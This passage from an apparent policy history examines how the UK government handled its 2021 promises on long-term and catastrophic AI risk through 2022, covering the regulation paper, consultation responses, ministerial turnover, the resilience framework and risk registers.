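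The first characteristic is adaptiveness. Engineers train AI systems on data, and the systems then act on patterns that people cannot easily see. It can therefore be very hard to explain why a system produced a particular output, which matters if the output decides somebody's medical treatment or a legal dispute. The second is autonomy. A system can make decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, so it may be unclear who is responsible for what it does.

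These are also two of the reasons why people worry about non-aligned AI. A system that nobody understands, and that acts without continuing control, might pursue something its makers did not want. The department came close to describing this problem when it wrote that AI systems may decide how to reach a goal in a way that had not been programmed "or even foreseen". But it treated this as a question of liability and concluded that an identifiable person or company must answer for the result. That rule is reasonable when a self-driving car causes a crash, but it would be of little help after a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

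The department then proposed six principles, based on those of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries:

1. AI should be safe, with precautions in proportion to the actual risk.
2. It should be technically secure and work as designed.
3. It should be transparent and explainable to an appropriate degree.
4. It should be fair, with each regulator deciding what fairness means in its field.
5. A legal person, whether a company or an individual, must be responsible for it.
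6. People should have ways to contest outcomes that affect them.

Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for data protection and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would interpret the principles and decide when companies had to follow them. The principles would have no legal force at first, and the department saw no need for legislation "at this stage". It wanted regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter.

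This approach rested on the view that the government should regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". The same language model is nearly harmless when it suggests a recipe but potentially dangerous when it suggests a dose of medicine, so it makes sense for the medicines regulator to oversee the medical use and to leave recipes unregulated. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), traces the approach back through several governments. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had considered superintelligent machines and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", and the government had agreed with it that existing regulators were best placed to act. The 2022 scheme mostly extended that policy, adding common principles to make regulators more consistent.

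### "Hypothetical" risks

In the executive summary, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wrote that it would ask regulators to "focus on high risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks associated with AI". This is the sentence most relevant to the 2021 declaration. The department repeated the point later in the paper, asking regulators to concentrate on uses of AI with "real, identifiable, unacceptable levels of risk".

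There is a good case for this. Regulators have limited staff and money, so a medicines regulator that spent its time on speculative dangers might miss software that was already misreading scans. Rules written for an imagined harm also tend to fit badly if the real harm turns out to be different, and companies bear the cost in the meantime.

The wording groups low risks with hypothetical ones, but a hypothetical risk can still be very high. A risk is low if the harm is unlikely or small, and hypothetical if nobody has yet seen it happen. The designers of a nuclear power station, for example, have to guard against serious accidents that have never occurred. Non-aligned AGI was hypothetical in 2022 because no such system existed, so a regulator who took the instruction literally would have had to set the subject aside however bad the outcome might be.

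The instruction also works only if evidence arrives in time. It usually does with faulty products, because a few early failures reveal the problem and the regulator can act before many people are harmed. With a catastrophe that cannot be undone, the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Two days after publication, a researcher in AI law raised this concern in *UK AI policy report content summary and its impact on EA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AGI.) The researcher thought the government's approach was generally sound, and better than the EU's, but feared that regulation would come only after the harm was done.

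The same post shows that sympathetic readers were unsure what to make of the paper. Its author thought the phrase "actual risk" in the safety principle could mean that ministers would not listen to long-term concerns, but could also be a sign that they were at least starting to think about AI safety. The author suggested that worries about AGI might fit under the second principle, on working as designed. That is plausible, since a non-aligned system would not be working as its designers intended. But the department asked only for reliability "under conditions of normal use", and much of the worry about AGI concerns how a system would behave in untested conditions.

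### A general model with no natural regulator

A worked example in the paper shows where the scheme would struggle. A start-up's product, built on a large language model, automates customer service and sales. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport described a large language model as one trained on vast amounts of data that can produce text or other content from a short prompt, and named OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's LaMDA as examples. The start-up wants to expand into legal, financial and perhaps medical advice, but hesitates because it does not know the rules and assumes that compliance will be expensive.

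Under the scheme, the relevant regulators would coordinate their guidance. They might tell the start-up which licences it needs, which standards apply and whether it must name a responsible individual. This is sensible for the start-up, which could then plan its products with less uncertainty and spend less on lawyers.

The example leaves out the company that trained the language model, however. Suppose the model had acquired an unplanned ability during training, such as finding weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid. Nobody would yet be using it for legal, financial or medical advice, so regulators in those fields would have no reason to examine it. When the start-up adopts the model, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask whether its financial advice is sound, and it may well be. The ability to attack a power grid would not affect the model's pension advice, and the start-up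 may not know that the model has this ability.

Some regulators have wider remits. The department noted that data protection law already covers the training of AI systems, so the Information Commissioner's Office could ask a developer about personal data in its training set. The Health and Safety Executive was studying AI in the workplace. Neither remit extends to deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. The department wrote that the principles could apply to anyone involved in an AI system's life cycle whose activities create risk, which would include developers. But they would apply only where a regulator decided that the risk needed managing, and it is hard to say which regulator would make that decision about a dangerous model.

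The department defended its reliance on existing regulators partly by arguing that new risks were unlikely to develop "in a consistent way across the entire economy". That is a fair description of AI built separately for each industry, but a much less safe assumption once hundreds of companies build on the same few models and inherit the same flaws. If one flaw caused a small problem in thirty industries on the same day, each regulator might record a minor incident, and none would be responsible for adding them up.

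The risk in the 2021 declaration is even harder to fit into a scheme that regulates uses. A non-aligned system might do harm while it was still on its developer's own computers, before anybody had sold or deployed it and so before there was any use to regulate.

The department did consider language models. A table of examples in the paper covers models that produce text and images, and lists concerns including leaks of private information, offensive output and the repetition of biases in the training data. These were the most visible problems with such models in mid-2022, four months before ChatGPT, and they all concern what a model produces for a user. The department listed "safety and control risks" for self-driving cars when the system meets something unfamiliar, but it did not raise control as a concern for general models.

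The department listed possible gaps among the questions it still had to consider, and did not rule out new powers for regulators. It expected to use them "by exception", where they were the only way to deal with a high-impact risk from "particular applications", so even these powers were tied to uses of AI. In the white paper of March 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology conceded that many AI risks do not fall neatly within any one regulator's remit.

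### What regulators were able to do

A regulator that wanted to look beyond its own sector might not have had the people to do so. *Common regulatory capacity for AI* (Aitken, Leslie and colleagues, 2022) reported interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different fields. The Office for AI had commissioned the study from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, and the UK Government highlighted it in its press release of 18 July.

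The researchers found "significant readiness gaps". Many regulators were at an early stage in dealing with AI, both as something to regulate and as a tool for their own work. They lacked knowledge and skills, coordinated too little with each other and found it hard to attract and keep specialists. Interviewees wanted a common vocabulary and a map of how organisations in different sectors were using AI, what risks this created and where nobody was responsible. They also saw a need to anticipate future risks. They thought existing forums covered only some regulators and had no secure funding.

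The Alan Turing Institute proposed a shared hub at a politically independent institution. Its staff would train regulators, develop tools for them, map risks, look for regulatory gaps and watch for new developments. Of the ideas before the government in July 2022, this came closest to a body that could have noticed a danger common to many sectors. But regulators would have joined voluntarily, and the hub would have had no power over AI developers. In its own paper, the department said only that it would consider "pooled capabilities" and secondments from industry and universities.

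The study is also the closest match from this period to "evaluating technical expertise in government", an example given in the assessment promise. The Office for AI commissioned it, and it evaluated expertise in public bodies. However, the strategy described this work with the Turing Institute separately, in its passage on regulators, as already in progress. The study's main findings are about regulators' everyday responsibilities and do not mention AGI or catastrophic risk. The AI Action Plan was the obvious place for officials to count the study towards the assessment promise, but they left it out.

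### Whether ministers had shelved long-term risk

Some passages in the regulation paper point the other way. As one of its next steps, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport wanted to make sure that the framework could be used to foresee future developments and reduce future risks. It would need to consider "an effective and holistic horizon scanning function", so that the approach could address "both immediate and long-term risks". The department would also consider whether the country needed new institutions to oversee the system and "anticipate future challenges". It wrote more than once that it could not rule out legislation. In a written statement to Parliament, *A pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), ministers likewise spoke of dealing with "existing risks" and being ready to identify new ones.

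One could conclude from the paper that the government had quietly set aside its concern about AGI. In September 2021 it took the risk seriously, and ten months later it told regulators not to dwell on hypothetical dangers. Or it may have been dividing the work. The instruction was addressed to regulators, and nobody expected the Financial Conduct Authority, for example, to study AGI. The strategy had also listed regulation and long-term risk as separate actions. On this reading, central government kept responsibility for long-term risk, so the regulation paper would not have covered it.

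The text fits the second interpretation better. The department told regulators where to direct their controls, but it did not tell civil servants to stop studying long-term risk. It provided for horizon scanning across the whole system as well as by individual regulators, and it left defence to develop its own approach to AI. A deliberate change of mind about AGI is also less likely because regulating by use had a long history, so ministers could have written most of the paper without thinking about AGI.

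But if central government had kept the task, the AI Action Plan should have shown some sign of it, since it covered central government and came out on the same day. It reported nothing. The horizon-scanning passage also fits poorly with this interpretation. Under the strategy, horizon scanning on AI safety was due by September 2022 at the latest, but in July the department was still planning to consider how to ensure that such a function existed. The department may have meant a different function, concerned only with keeping regulation up to date. If not, the passage suggests little progress on the strategy's commitment.

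The strategy also makes this division less clear. In it, the UK government said it would use the white paper to set out its position on "the potential risks and harms posed by AI technologies", without excluding long-term ones. The July 2022 paper previewed that white paper, so it could reasonably have included a sentence on where long-term risk belonged. The most likely explanation for the omission is that ministers had not rejected the 2021 concern but had not given anyone the job of acting on it. Regulators had instructions to focus on other risks, and central government planned to consider horizon scanning.

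### Responses to the call for views

The department asked six questions about its proposals, covering the problems with existing regulation, the reliance on existing regulators, the principles, how to put them into practice, companies that work in several countries, and data for monitoring. None was about general-purpose systems or long-term risk, though respondents could raise either when asked what was missing from the principles.

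Jess Whittlestone wrote *Response to “Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI”* on behalf of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), the think tank that had helped to assess the Defence AI Strategy a few weeks earlier. Whittlestone agreed that regulating by context had many advantages, since the danger of an AI system often depends on how people use it, but thought that some harms would fall between regulators, such as those from AI in "dual-use" science, research that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Whittlestone also pointed to the trend towards more general-purpose systems and thought that keeping up with the speed of progress would be one of the hardest tasks for the new regime.

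Whittlestone made three recommendations. A central body, such as the Office for AI or the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, should invest in ways to monitor progress in AI and the inputs that drive it. The Office for AI should explore methods for anticipating future developments. The white paper should deal specifically with foundation models, large models (such as the one behind the start-up's product) that developers can adapt to many tasks. Broad principles would not be enough unless somebody had a clear mandate to find gaps and the capacity to fill them.

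The recommendation on monitoring closely resembles the government's 2021 promise. Whittlestone was in regular contact with officials and was still asking for monitoring a year later. Officials may have started work that outsiders did not know about, but it is more likely that they had done little.

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry*, which Whittlestone and co-authors submitted as evidence to a House of Commons committee, was more direct about extreme risks. They argued that Britain was well placed to lead on understanding and managing these risks, and that this might require regulation that cut across sectors and acted in advance. By 2024 CLTR said outright that a purely sector-specific approach would not deal with the risks of highly capable general-purpose systems.

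Another critic, the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, was concerned about harms to people's rights in the present. In its *ORG response to AI policy paper* (2022), it argued that ministers were encouraging companies to take risks and leaving everyone else to deal with the consequences. It also thought that "innovation" meant little unless the government weighed a technology's benefits against its harms. These objections are about who bears the consequences of careless AI, and they would apply with even more force to a catastrophe.

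The government received more than 130 responses and met 39 interested parties. In an annex to the white paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sorted this feedback into six themes: the benefits of AI to society, the scope of the rules, the use of principles, central coordination, legal liability, and compatibility with other countries' rules. Most respondents supported relying on existing regulators. Many wanted more coordination, and several asked the government to define "unacceptable risk" centrally. Some proposed a new central body that would map risks across sectors, look for gaps and watch for new developments, much as the Turing Institute's researchers had suggested.

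AGI is not one of the six themes, and the summary of responses does not mention it. Foundation models appear in the summary once, under liability. Some respondents wanted regulators to place more responsibility on the large companies that usually develop these models, so that smaller companies building on them would face less legal risk. This would have put obligations on the developers missing from the start-up example, but the respondents' stated aim was to help innovation and competition. The summary may understate concern about extreme risk, because officials were looking for common themes and could easily have left out a point that only a few specialists raised. Still, it suggests that ministers faced little wider pressure over AGI in the summer of 2022. Progress on the 2021 promises therefore depended on officials' own motivation, and resources for that kind of work were scarce. A commenter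 on the Effective Altruism Forum post, who worked in the field, wrote that it was hard to get resources for detecting future risks, as opposed to "simply firefighting" neglected ones.

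## The second half of 2022: changes of government, a late white paper and the resilience review

Boris Johnson had already announced his resignation when the government published the AI Action Plan and the regulation paper on 18 July 2022, and Britain had two more prime ministers before the end of October. The government had made no visible progress on its AGI promises in the ten months before this upheaval, so the changes of prime minister are at most a partial explanation for the lack of progress on long-term AI risk, though they may well have delayed the white paper by a few months.

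### Who was responsible for AI

Johnson said on 7 July that he would step down, after dozens of ministers had resigned. Chris Philp, the digital minister at DCMS, and George Freeman, the science minister at BEIS, had both dealt with AI and were among those who resigned. The Office for AI belonged to both departments, so changes in either could affect it. Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September, announced her resignation on 20 October and handed over to Rishi Sunak on 25 October.

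| Post | Under Johnson | Under Truss (6 September to 25 October 2022) | Under Sunak (from 25 October 2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture secretary (DCMS) | Nadine Dorries | Michelle Donelan | Michelle Donelan |
| Business secretary (BEIS) | Kwasi Kwarteng | Jacob Rees-Mogg | Grant Shapps |
| Digital minister (DCMS) | Chris Philp until 7 July 2022, then Damian Collins | Damian Collins | Paul Scully, from 27 October |
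| Science minister (BEIS) | George Freeman until 7 July 2022, then vacant | Nusrat Ghani | George Freeman, from 26 October |

In February 2023 Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Dods Political Intelligence's *Unlocking innovation* (2024) notes that DSIT housed the Office for AI. Donelan and Scully both moved to DSIT, so the ministers closest to AI policy stayed the same from late October.

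Turnover does not seem to have caused the inaction. If it had, we would expect to find work that was under way before July 2022 and then stopped, but the government had nothing to report in the AI Action Plan on either the assessment promise or the catastrophic-risk promise. The ten months between the strategy and the plan were the strategy's most settled period before 2023. Johnson, Dorries and Kwarteng were in post throughout, and Philp and Freeman left only eleven days before the plan appeared.

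Some AI work also continued through the worst of the disruption. The call for views on the regulation paper closed on 26 September, as planned, and the AI Standards Hub, led by the Alan Turing Institute, opened in October, the month Truss resigned. Officials can finish an agreed project without much attention from ministers, but they are less likely to begin an open-ended study of AGI for a minister who may be gone in a few weeks. Ministerial turnover is therefore a reasonable explanation for why nobody acted on the promises that autumn, but it does not explain why those promises committed the government to so little.

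An earlier reshuffle may have mattered more. Oliver Dowden ran DCMS while officials were preparing the National AI Strategy, but left on 15 September 2021, a week before its publication. Dorries therefore took over promises she had played little part in making. This may have made no difference, though, as there is no particular sign that Dowden cared about the passage on AGI.

### The white paper slips twice

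The white paper on AI regulation was due in early 2022. In July 2022 ministers moved it to late 2022, and in August the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) told clients to expect it then. DCMS was still drafting it in December, according to Linkomies's *UK AI developments*. The new department presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023.

If "early 2022" meant by the end of March, the paper was about a year late. Ministers had announced about nine months of that delay before Truss took office. The changes of government could account for the last three months, when a new culture secretary had to approve a policy her predecessor had begun and officials had to work through responses to the call for views. Creating DSIT seven weeks before publication may also have taken some time.

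The delay mattered for long-term risk because the government had said it would use the white paper to set out its position on the risks and harms of AI. Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) point out in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* that the strategy had otherwise done little to update the national position on AI governance. Until the white paper appeared, ministers could defer almost any question about AI risk by referring to it.

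### A direct question about human-level AI

Scully gave an answer of this kind in February 2023 to written question 143798. The question, tabled on 9 February, asked what assessment the department had made of "the safety of human-level machine learning systems" and how it was supporting research on AI safety. Its wording is close to that of the assessment promise.

Paul Scully's reply on 20 February did not mention any such assessment, finished or in progress. He said the Office for AI was "working at pace" on the white paper and that regulation should focus on "real risks" from the use of AI. The approach would also "look for ways to ensure effective horizon scanning", covering both immediate and long-term risks. The strategy's deadline for horizon scanning on AI safety had passed about five months earlier, but Scully still described such scanning as future work, in much the same words as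 DCMS had used in July.

On research, Scully cited general funding for AI through UKRI and £8.5 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council for "safe and ethical AI", which appears to be the ethics programme already listed in the AI Action Plan. Such research can be valuable, but it is a weak answer to a question about human-level systems. He also mentioned the Standards Hub and the roadmap for AI assurance.

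Scully may have left out an internal note on AGI, but he could have mentioned work in progress without revealing any findings. His answer is good evidence that, nearly a year and a half after the strategy, the Office for AI had no substantial assessment to cite.

Ministers had been similarly vague before the strategy, which changed what the government promised but made little difference to what a minister could report. In June 2021 an MP or peer asked DCMS what assessment it had made of the threats and opportunities of AI. Matt Warman, then a DCMS minister, replied that the government was aware of "a broad range of views" and informed of the risks, and then turned to a review of how the public sector was adopting AI (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport*, 2021).

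### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into the governance of AI on 20 October 2022 (UK Parliament, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*), also the day Truss announced her resignation. The inquiry gave the government another opportunity to explain itself. Evidence was due by 25 November, according to *UK Parliament consultation* (2022), a notice from the ICO, the data protection regulator.

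DCMS and BEIS sent the inquiry a joint written submission. It is one of 103 entries in the list of written evidence in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), the interim report the committee produced under its later name. DeepMind, Google and Microsoft also sent evidence, as did two specialists on extreme risk, Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the latter as part of a group.

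The committee held its first hearing on 25 January 2023, with two Oxford researchers, Michael Osborne and Michael Cohen. Over the next four months it heard from technology companies, doctors, teachers, musicians' representatives and the police. The interim report's list of witnesses includes no ministers and nobody from the Office for AI. This was partly the committee's choice, since committees often question ministers last, but it meant that MPs had not yet been able to ask a minister in that inquiry what had become of the 2021 promises.

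The committee included an "existential challenge" among the twelve challenges that it said AI governance must meet. But it was wary of the subject, and wrote that people should not view the technology as creating "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". An MP who agreed would have had little reason to press the government on AGI.

### From resilience strategy to resilience framework

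Outside AI policy, the government had not yet delivered the review of emerging technologies it had promised for the National Resilience Strategy, its plan for preparing the country for emergencies. AI had featured in early thinking about the strategy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* says that in July 2021 Penny Mordaunt, then a Cabinet Office minister, wanted to understand, on an unprecedented scale, "the prospects of humanity against AI, hostile acts and natural disasters".

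In *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published on 3 December 2021, the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning also pressed the government to look further ahead. Much of the committee's criticism concerned the National Security Risk Assessment, a classified document in which officials rank the most serious emergencies facing the country by likelihood and impact. For most risks, officials considered only the next two years. The committee wanted a standard period of five years, plus a 15-year assessment for the most significant risks, chronic or unlikely risks, and risks whose timing could not be predicted.

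The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), published on 17 March, rejected two of the committee's recommendations outright. One would have made operators of critical infrastructure publish audited continuity plans, and the other would have paid volunteers for days of work missed in an emergency. Ministers agreed with most of the rest, at least in principle, but they offered a time horizon of "up to 5 years" where appropriate. They thought forecasts of malicious risks, such as terrorism, were too uncertain to use beyond two years.

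The shorter horizon made it very hard for AGI to enter the assessment. If officials had thought in 2022 that an AI catastrophe could not happen within five years but had a 10% chance of happening within fifteen, a five-year assessment would have given it a likelihood of zero. The committee's longer one would have made it one of the most serious risks on the list. The Cabinet Office had a fair point that a 15-year probability for an unprecedented event would be largely guesswork, but leaving the event out amounts to a more optimistic guess that it will not happen.

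The Cabinet Office's response did not mention AI. The closest reference was to a new "Technology and Science Insights" function in the Government Office for Science, which would provide information on emerging technologies and do horizon scanning. That team could have looked at AGI, but its role was to support the Office for Science and Technology Strategy, and the response did not connect it with the promised review or with AI safety.

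On 19 December 2022 the UK Government (2022) published *The UK Government Resilience Framework*, the result of the resilience work. Because of the new name, some peers thought the national resilience strategy was still to come. In a Lords debate on 12 January 2023 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2023), a Cabinet Office minister explained that "national resilience strategy" had been the framework's working title. If so, the promised review of emerging technologies should have been in the framework.

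The framework introduced real reforms, including a Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office, a Head of Resilience and a promised annual statement to Parliament on risk. By 2030 every risk, including "complex and catastrophic" ones, was to have a clear owner in government. This could have helped with the catastrophic-risk promise, which had no named lead. But the chapter on risk refers only in general terms to the challenges of "rapid technological change". It does not discuss AI as a danger or review the approach to emerging technologies. The framework's clearest reference to machine learning is as a tool for analysing data about emergencies.

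Dowden, by then back in government as Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, signed the foreword. He had run DCMS while the AI strategy was being prepared, and was now in charge of the document that was due to fulfil one of its promises. Despite this unusual continuity, the framework did not give AI much prominence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed the framework but thought that extreme risks from AI, climate and biosecurity "should feature more prominently". It asked for a horizon of 15 to 25 years for catastrophic and existential risks, perhaps with a separate register for them.

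### What peers heard about AGI

One member of the Lords committee told the January debate that he had joined it hoping to deal with existential risks, particularly those from new technologies such as AI. He said the committee had instead found that planning was inadequate for long-term risks, including AGI, and even for medium-term ones. The committee had finished its report in November 2021, only two months after the AI strategy, so this judgement applies to the system the government was promising to improve and is not evidence of whether officials later kept the promise.

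The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said the government had once treated a huge solar storm, like the one in 1859, as a once-in-a-century event, then reclassified it as a once-in-200-years event after more than a century passed without one. He thought this an odd way to treat probability, and suggested asking whether the country would want to be able to survive such an event if it happened. That question suits AGI much better than a calculation based on past frequency, because there are no past cases of AGI to count.

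Another peer complained that the country had had "an even greater number of Prime Ministers" than years in the recent past, and that the government had made risks worse through structural failures. His main example was the abolition of a ministerial committee on threats and hazards, which happened shortly before Covid, well before the changes of prime minister in 2022. The government had set up a replacement by March 2022, and in January 2023 the minister again described a new sub-committee for resilience. This repeated reorganisation probably made long-term work harder.

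The minister listed AI with climate change among the "chronic" risks, which pose continuous challenges and need a different response from acute risks such as floods or terrorism. When another peer asked whether the government would look beyond five years, she replied that the main focus was on the next five and offered to discuss the point further.

### AI in the National Risk Register

The 2022 National Security Risk Assessment is classified, and public documents do not show whether it covered AGI. According to a UK Government press release, officials had changed the assessment's method that year to look further ahead and use more data. The minister told peers that the assessment had also received a good deal of outside challenge. The government had decided to treat chronic risks separately from acute ones within it.

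The National Risk Register, the public counterpart of the assessment, provides some indirect evidence of whether officials considered AI in 2022. In the 2023 edition, which followed the new assessment, the government described AI as a chronic risk. According to the technology news site OODA Loop, this was the first time it had officially classed AI as a security threat. The UK Government's *Foreword* to the register cites AI as an example of a technology that brings opportunities "but also a number of risks". Officials may therefore have discussed AI while preparing the 2022 assessment, but they may equally have added it in 2023, when public concern about it was much greater.

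The "chronic" label suits some AI harms, such as a gradual increase in disinformation. The UK Government's progress report of December 2023 defined chronic risks as challenges that "build incrementally", whereas acute risks are likely to appear as emergencies. Loss of control of an advanced AI system could be either. People might hand over decisions to machines little by little, or a system might escape its developer's control over a weekend. In the second case, ministers would need an emergency plan, which a general entry among the chronic risks would not provide.

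In February 2026 Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios for loss of control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister in the Labour government, answered on 25 February that the government kept all the register's risks under review, but he did not commit to including the scenarios. The 2025 edition listed AI as a chronic risk, and the Chronic Risks Analysis, the government's first dedicated assessment of medium- and long-term challenges, also covered it. Jarvis added that DSIT had its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

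By recording loss of control as a risk, DSIT is doing part of what the assessment promise described. If no official risk register included the subject in 2022, the entry also shows how long it took to reach one. Roberts and colleagues describe the government's proposal, in the March 2023 white paper, for a risk register covering AI across the economy. DSIT's register seems more likely to come from that proposal than from the resilience review. Jarvis did not say in the answer how likely DSIT considers a loss of control or who would lead the response. The National Risk Register is more useful than DSIT's to hospitals, councils and companies making emergency plans, because they can read it.

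### ChatGPT and the end of the year

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, on 30 November 2022. The deadline for submitting evidence to the Commons inquiry had passed five days earlier. In early December the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published a report on AI assurance which, according to Linkomies, covered recruitment, finance and self-driving vehicles. The Resilience Framework followed on 19 December. Officials must have written most of both documents before anyone outside OpenAI could judge how popular ChatGPT would be, so neither is good evidence of how the government reacted to it.

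Scully's written answer of February 2023 is a better test, because he gave it almost twelve weeks after ChatGPT's release. He mentioned neither ChatGPT nor language models, even though the question was about human-level systems. The Commons committee later wrote that how fast such tools had spread surprised "even well-informed observers". British officials knew about the underlying technology, which DCMS had discussed in the July regulation paper. But the government had promised in 2021 to monitor progress in AI more precisely and quickly, and in February 2023 its minister was still looking for ways to do so.

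## Work with security agencies and researchers, September 2021 to December 2022

No government work dedicated to AGI can be identified between the National AI Strategy and the end of 2022. The closest to progress on the assessment promise was a study of regulators' skills, which officials never linked to the promise. There was slightly more progress on the catastrophic-risk promise, because the Ministry of Defence consulted three research centres while writing the Defence AI Strategy. Researchers worried about AGI also sent the government plenty of advice, mostly on their own initiative or in reply to open calls for evidence, but it is hard to tell what officials did with it.

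### Civilian government

Some of the best evidence of the Office for AI's work comes from its meetings with the AI Council, the expert committee that was supposed to hold the government to account. Officials briefed the Council on the National AI Strategy on 9 September 2021, two weeks before publication. The minutes describe the strategy's third pillar as a "pro-innovation regulatory and governance framework that protects the public" (AI Council, 2021). Members discussed the strategy's timing, the coming Spending Review and their own part in delivery.

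On 28 April 2022 the Council had an hour to discuss the draft AI Action Plan and the white paper. Eleven members attended, including Lila Ibrahim of DeepMind. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2022), members asked whether officials could report progress on the strategy's actions in more detail. Officials would then have had to report on the promises about assessment and catastrophic risk, even if only to say that work had not started. They do not seem to have taken up the idea. When the plan came out in July, the lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *UK's National AI Strategy and governance*, found it "not straightforward" to match the reported results to the strategy's actions.

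The AI Council met again on 27 September 2022, a year after the strategy. Jill Carman, deputy head of the Office for AI, reported on delivery. She said the team was still refining its work programme for the coming year and wanted members' views on priorities. The minutes contain nothing about AGI, long-term risk or catastrophic risk (AI Council, 2022). Members asked how the government would measure risk, but they were discussing the July 2022 regulation paper. They agreed to set up one new subcommittee, on skills.

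These minutes are short and may omit a passing remark about AGI. However, the secretariat did record a discussion of AI safety research at the Council's last meeting, in June 2023, when members considered where the UK should concentrate such research and wanted to influence AI technologies before companies released them (AI Council, 2023). The subject was therefore probably not on the agenda at either of the 2022 meetings.

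Officials' other appearances that year followed the same pattern. Tom Rodden, the chief scientific adviser at DCMS, spoke about delivering the strategy shortly before the AI Action Plan came out. His slide on governance listed technical standards, good practice, and the government's own use of AI as an example to others. In January 2022 Nick Swanson, another deputy head of the Office for AI, presented the planned white paper to the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). Members liked the proposed options, according to the minutes. The Office for AI also held a round table on governance with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences. Participants looked a decade ahead, but they considered how AI would change society alongside climate change, Covid-19 and Britain's departure from the EU.

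All this suggests that the white paper, which had a deadline, took up much of the Office for AI's time.

A search for job advertisements found no Office for AI post on long-term risk from 2021 or 2022, only later ones such as those in the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory's *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute*, a notice from early 2024. A search for freedom-of-information replies about the two promises found none. Neither result is strong evidence, because government job adverts usually disappear from the web after they close, and a freedom-of-information reply may not become public unless the department or the requester posts it online. A secondment could leave even less of a trace, perhaps only a line on someone's CV.

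In the 2024 notice, the government called the AI Safety Institute the "first state-backed organisation focused on advanced AI safety for the public interest". Officials would probably have been more careful with the word "first" if the Office for AI had already had a dedicated team, so the phrase is some evidence that it did not. But a few officials meeting once a month would not have counted as an organisation, and such a group would have been enough to meet the assessment promise.

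The strategy gave two examples of what the assessment would involve, and there was some work related to each. The first example was evaluating technical expertise in government. Alan Turing Institute researchers presented the results of their study of regulators' skills to the Council in September 2022. Council members replied that the government must make sure regulators had the expertise they needed. The government does not appear to have published a similar review of its own departments, which would have had to carry out the assessment.

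The second example was the value of research infrastructure. The government was reviewing computing capacity in the summer of 2022, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), which worries about extreme risks, sent evidence to the review on 8 August. The review was about computing power, not AGI.

In a later history, Ritchie and colleagues noted that the strategy ended with a section proposing future work on catastrophic dangers, but they too did not report that anybody had done it. They moved on to standards, assurance and the regulation paper. Their subject was regulation, so they could reasonably have left out an internal assessment. But one of them, Markus Anderljung, was in the group that commented on drafts of the Defence AI Strategy, and he would probably have heard of a large civilian project on catastrophic dangers.

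### The security bodies

The intelligence agencies publish little about their work, so it matters which kinds of AI work they were willing to discuss. GCHQ's entry in the AI Action Plan covered rules for its own use of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ and advises the public and companies on computer security, was more open. In the National AI Strategy, the UK government said the centre had already led a report for a European standards body on the security of AI's "data supply chain", the route by which training data reaches a developer. In 2022 the centre also published guidance on machine learning security.

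This work concerns attacks on AI systems. An attacker might slip false examples into the training data so that a model learns the wrong thing, or slightly change an image so that a model misreads it. Such attacks were already possible in 2022. Defences against them would also be useful for more advanced AI, since a company that cannot stop a hostile state from stealing or corrupting a dangerous model has in one sense lost control of it. But a misaligned system would be dangerous even if nobody attacked it. The guidance is therefore evidence that a security agency was working on AI risk, but not that it was working on AGI.

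The third security-related body is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre set up at the Alan Turing Institute in 2022 to inform security policy. It gave officials and academics a place to work together on subjects that an agency would rarely discuss in public. In August 2023, CETaS and CLTR published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for policymakers. The Turing Institute's defence and security programme supported the research, though the views were the authors' own. A partnership between a security research centre and a think tank on extreme risks is close to what the catastrophic-risk promise described. But the guide appeared after the government had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, by which time many more people were working on the subject.

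The Ministry of Defence provides the only clear link between the 2021 promises and later work by a security body. In the strategy's section on AGI, the government said that "we must maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". Nine months later, in the Defence AI Strategy, the ministry promised to "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats", and added the words about extreme and even existential risks. The match is long enough that whoever drafted the defence passage was probably working from the 2021 section, or had helped to write it.

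The repetition shows that at least one official outside the Office for AI had read the section on AGI and treated it as something to follow up. It also limits what the outside researchers can take credit for. Whittlestone and colleagues described the commitment as reflecting their recommendations, but half of it was existing government language. They more likely contributed the reference to extreme and existential risks, which was the more important half.

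If the researchers' other work with the ministry went beyond comments on a draft, it may be the closest the government came to delivering its catastrophic-risk promise in this period. The work involved a defence body and leading researchers, and some of it probably concerned extreme risks. But no report or meeting record from it appears to be public.

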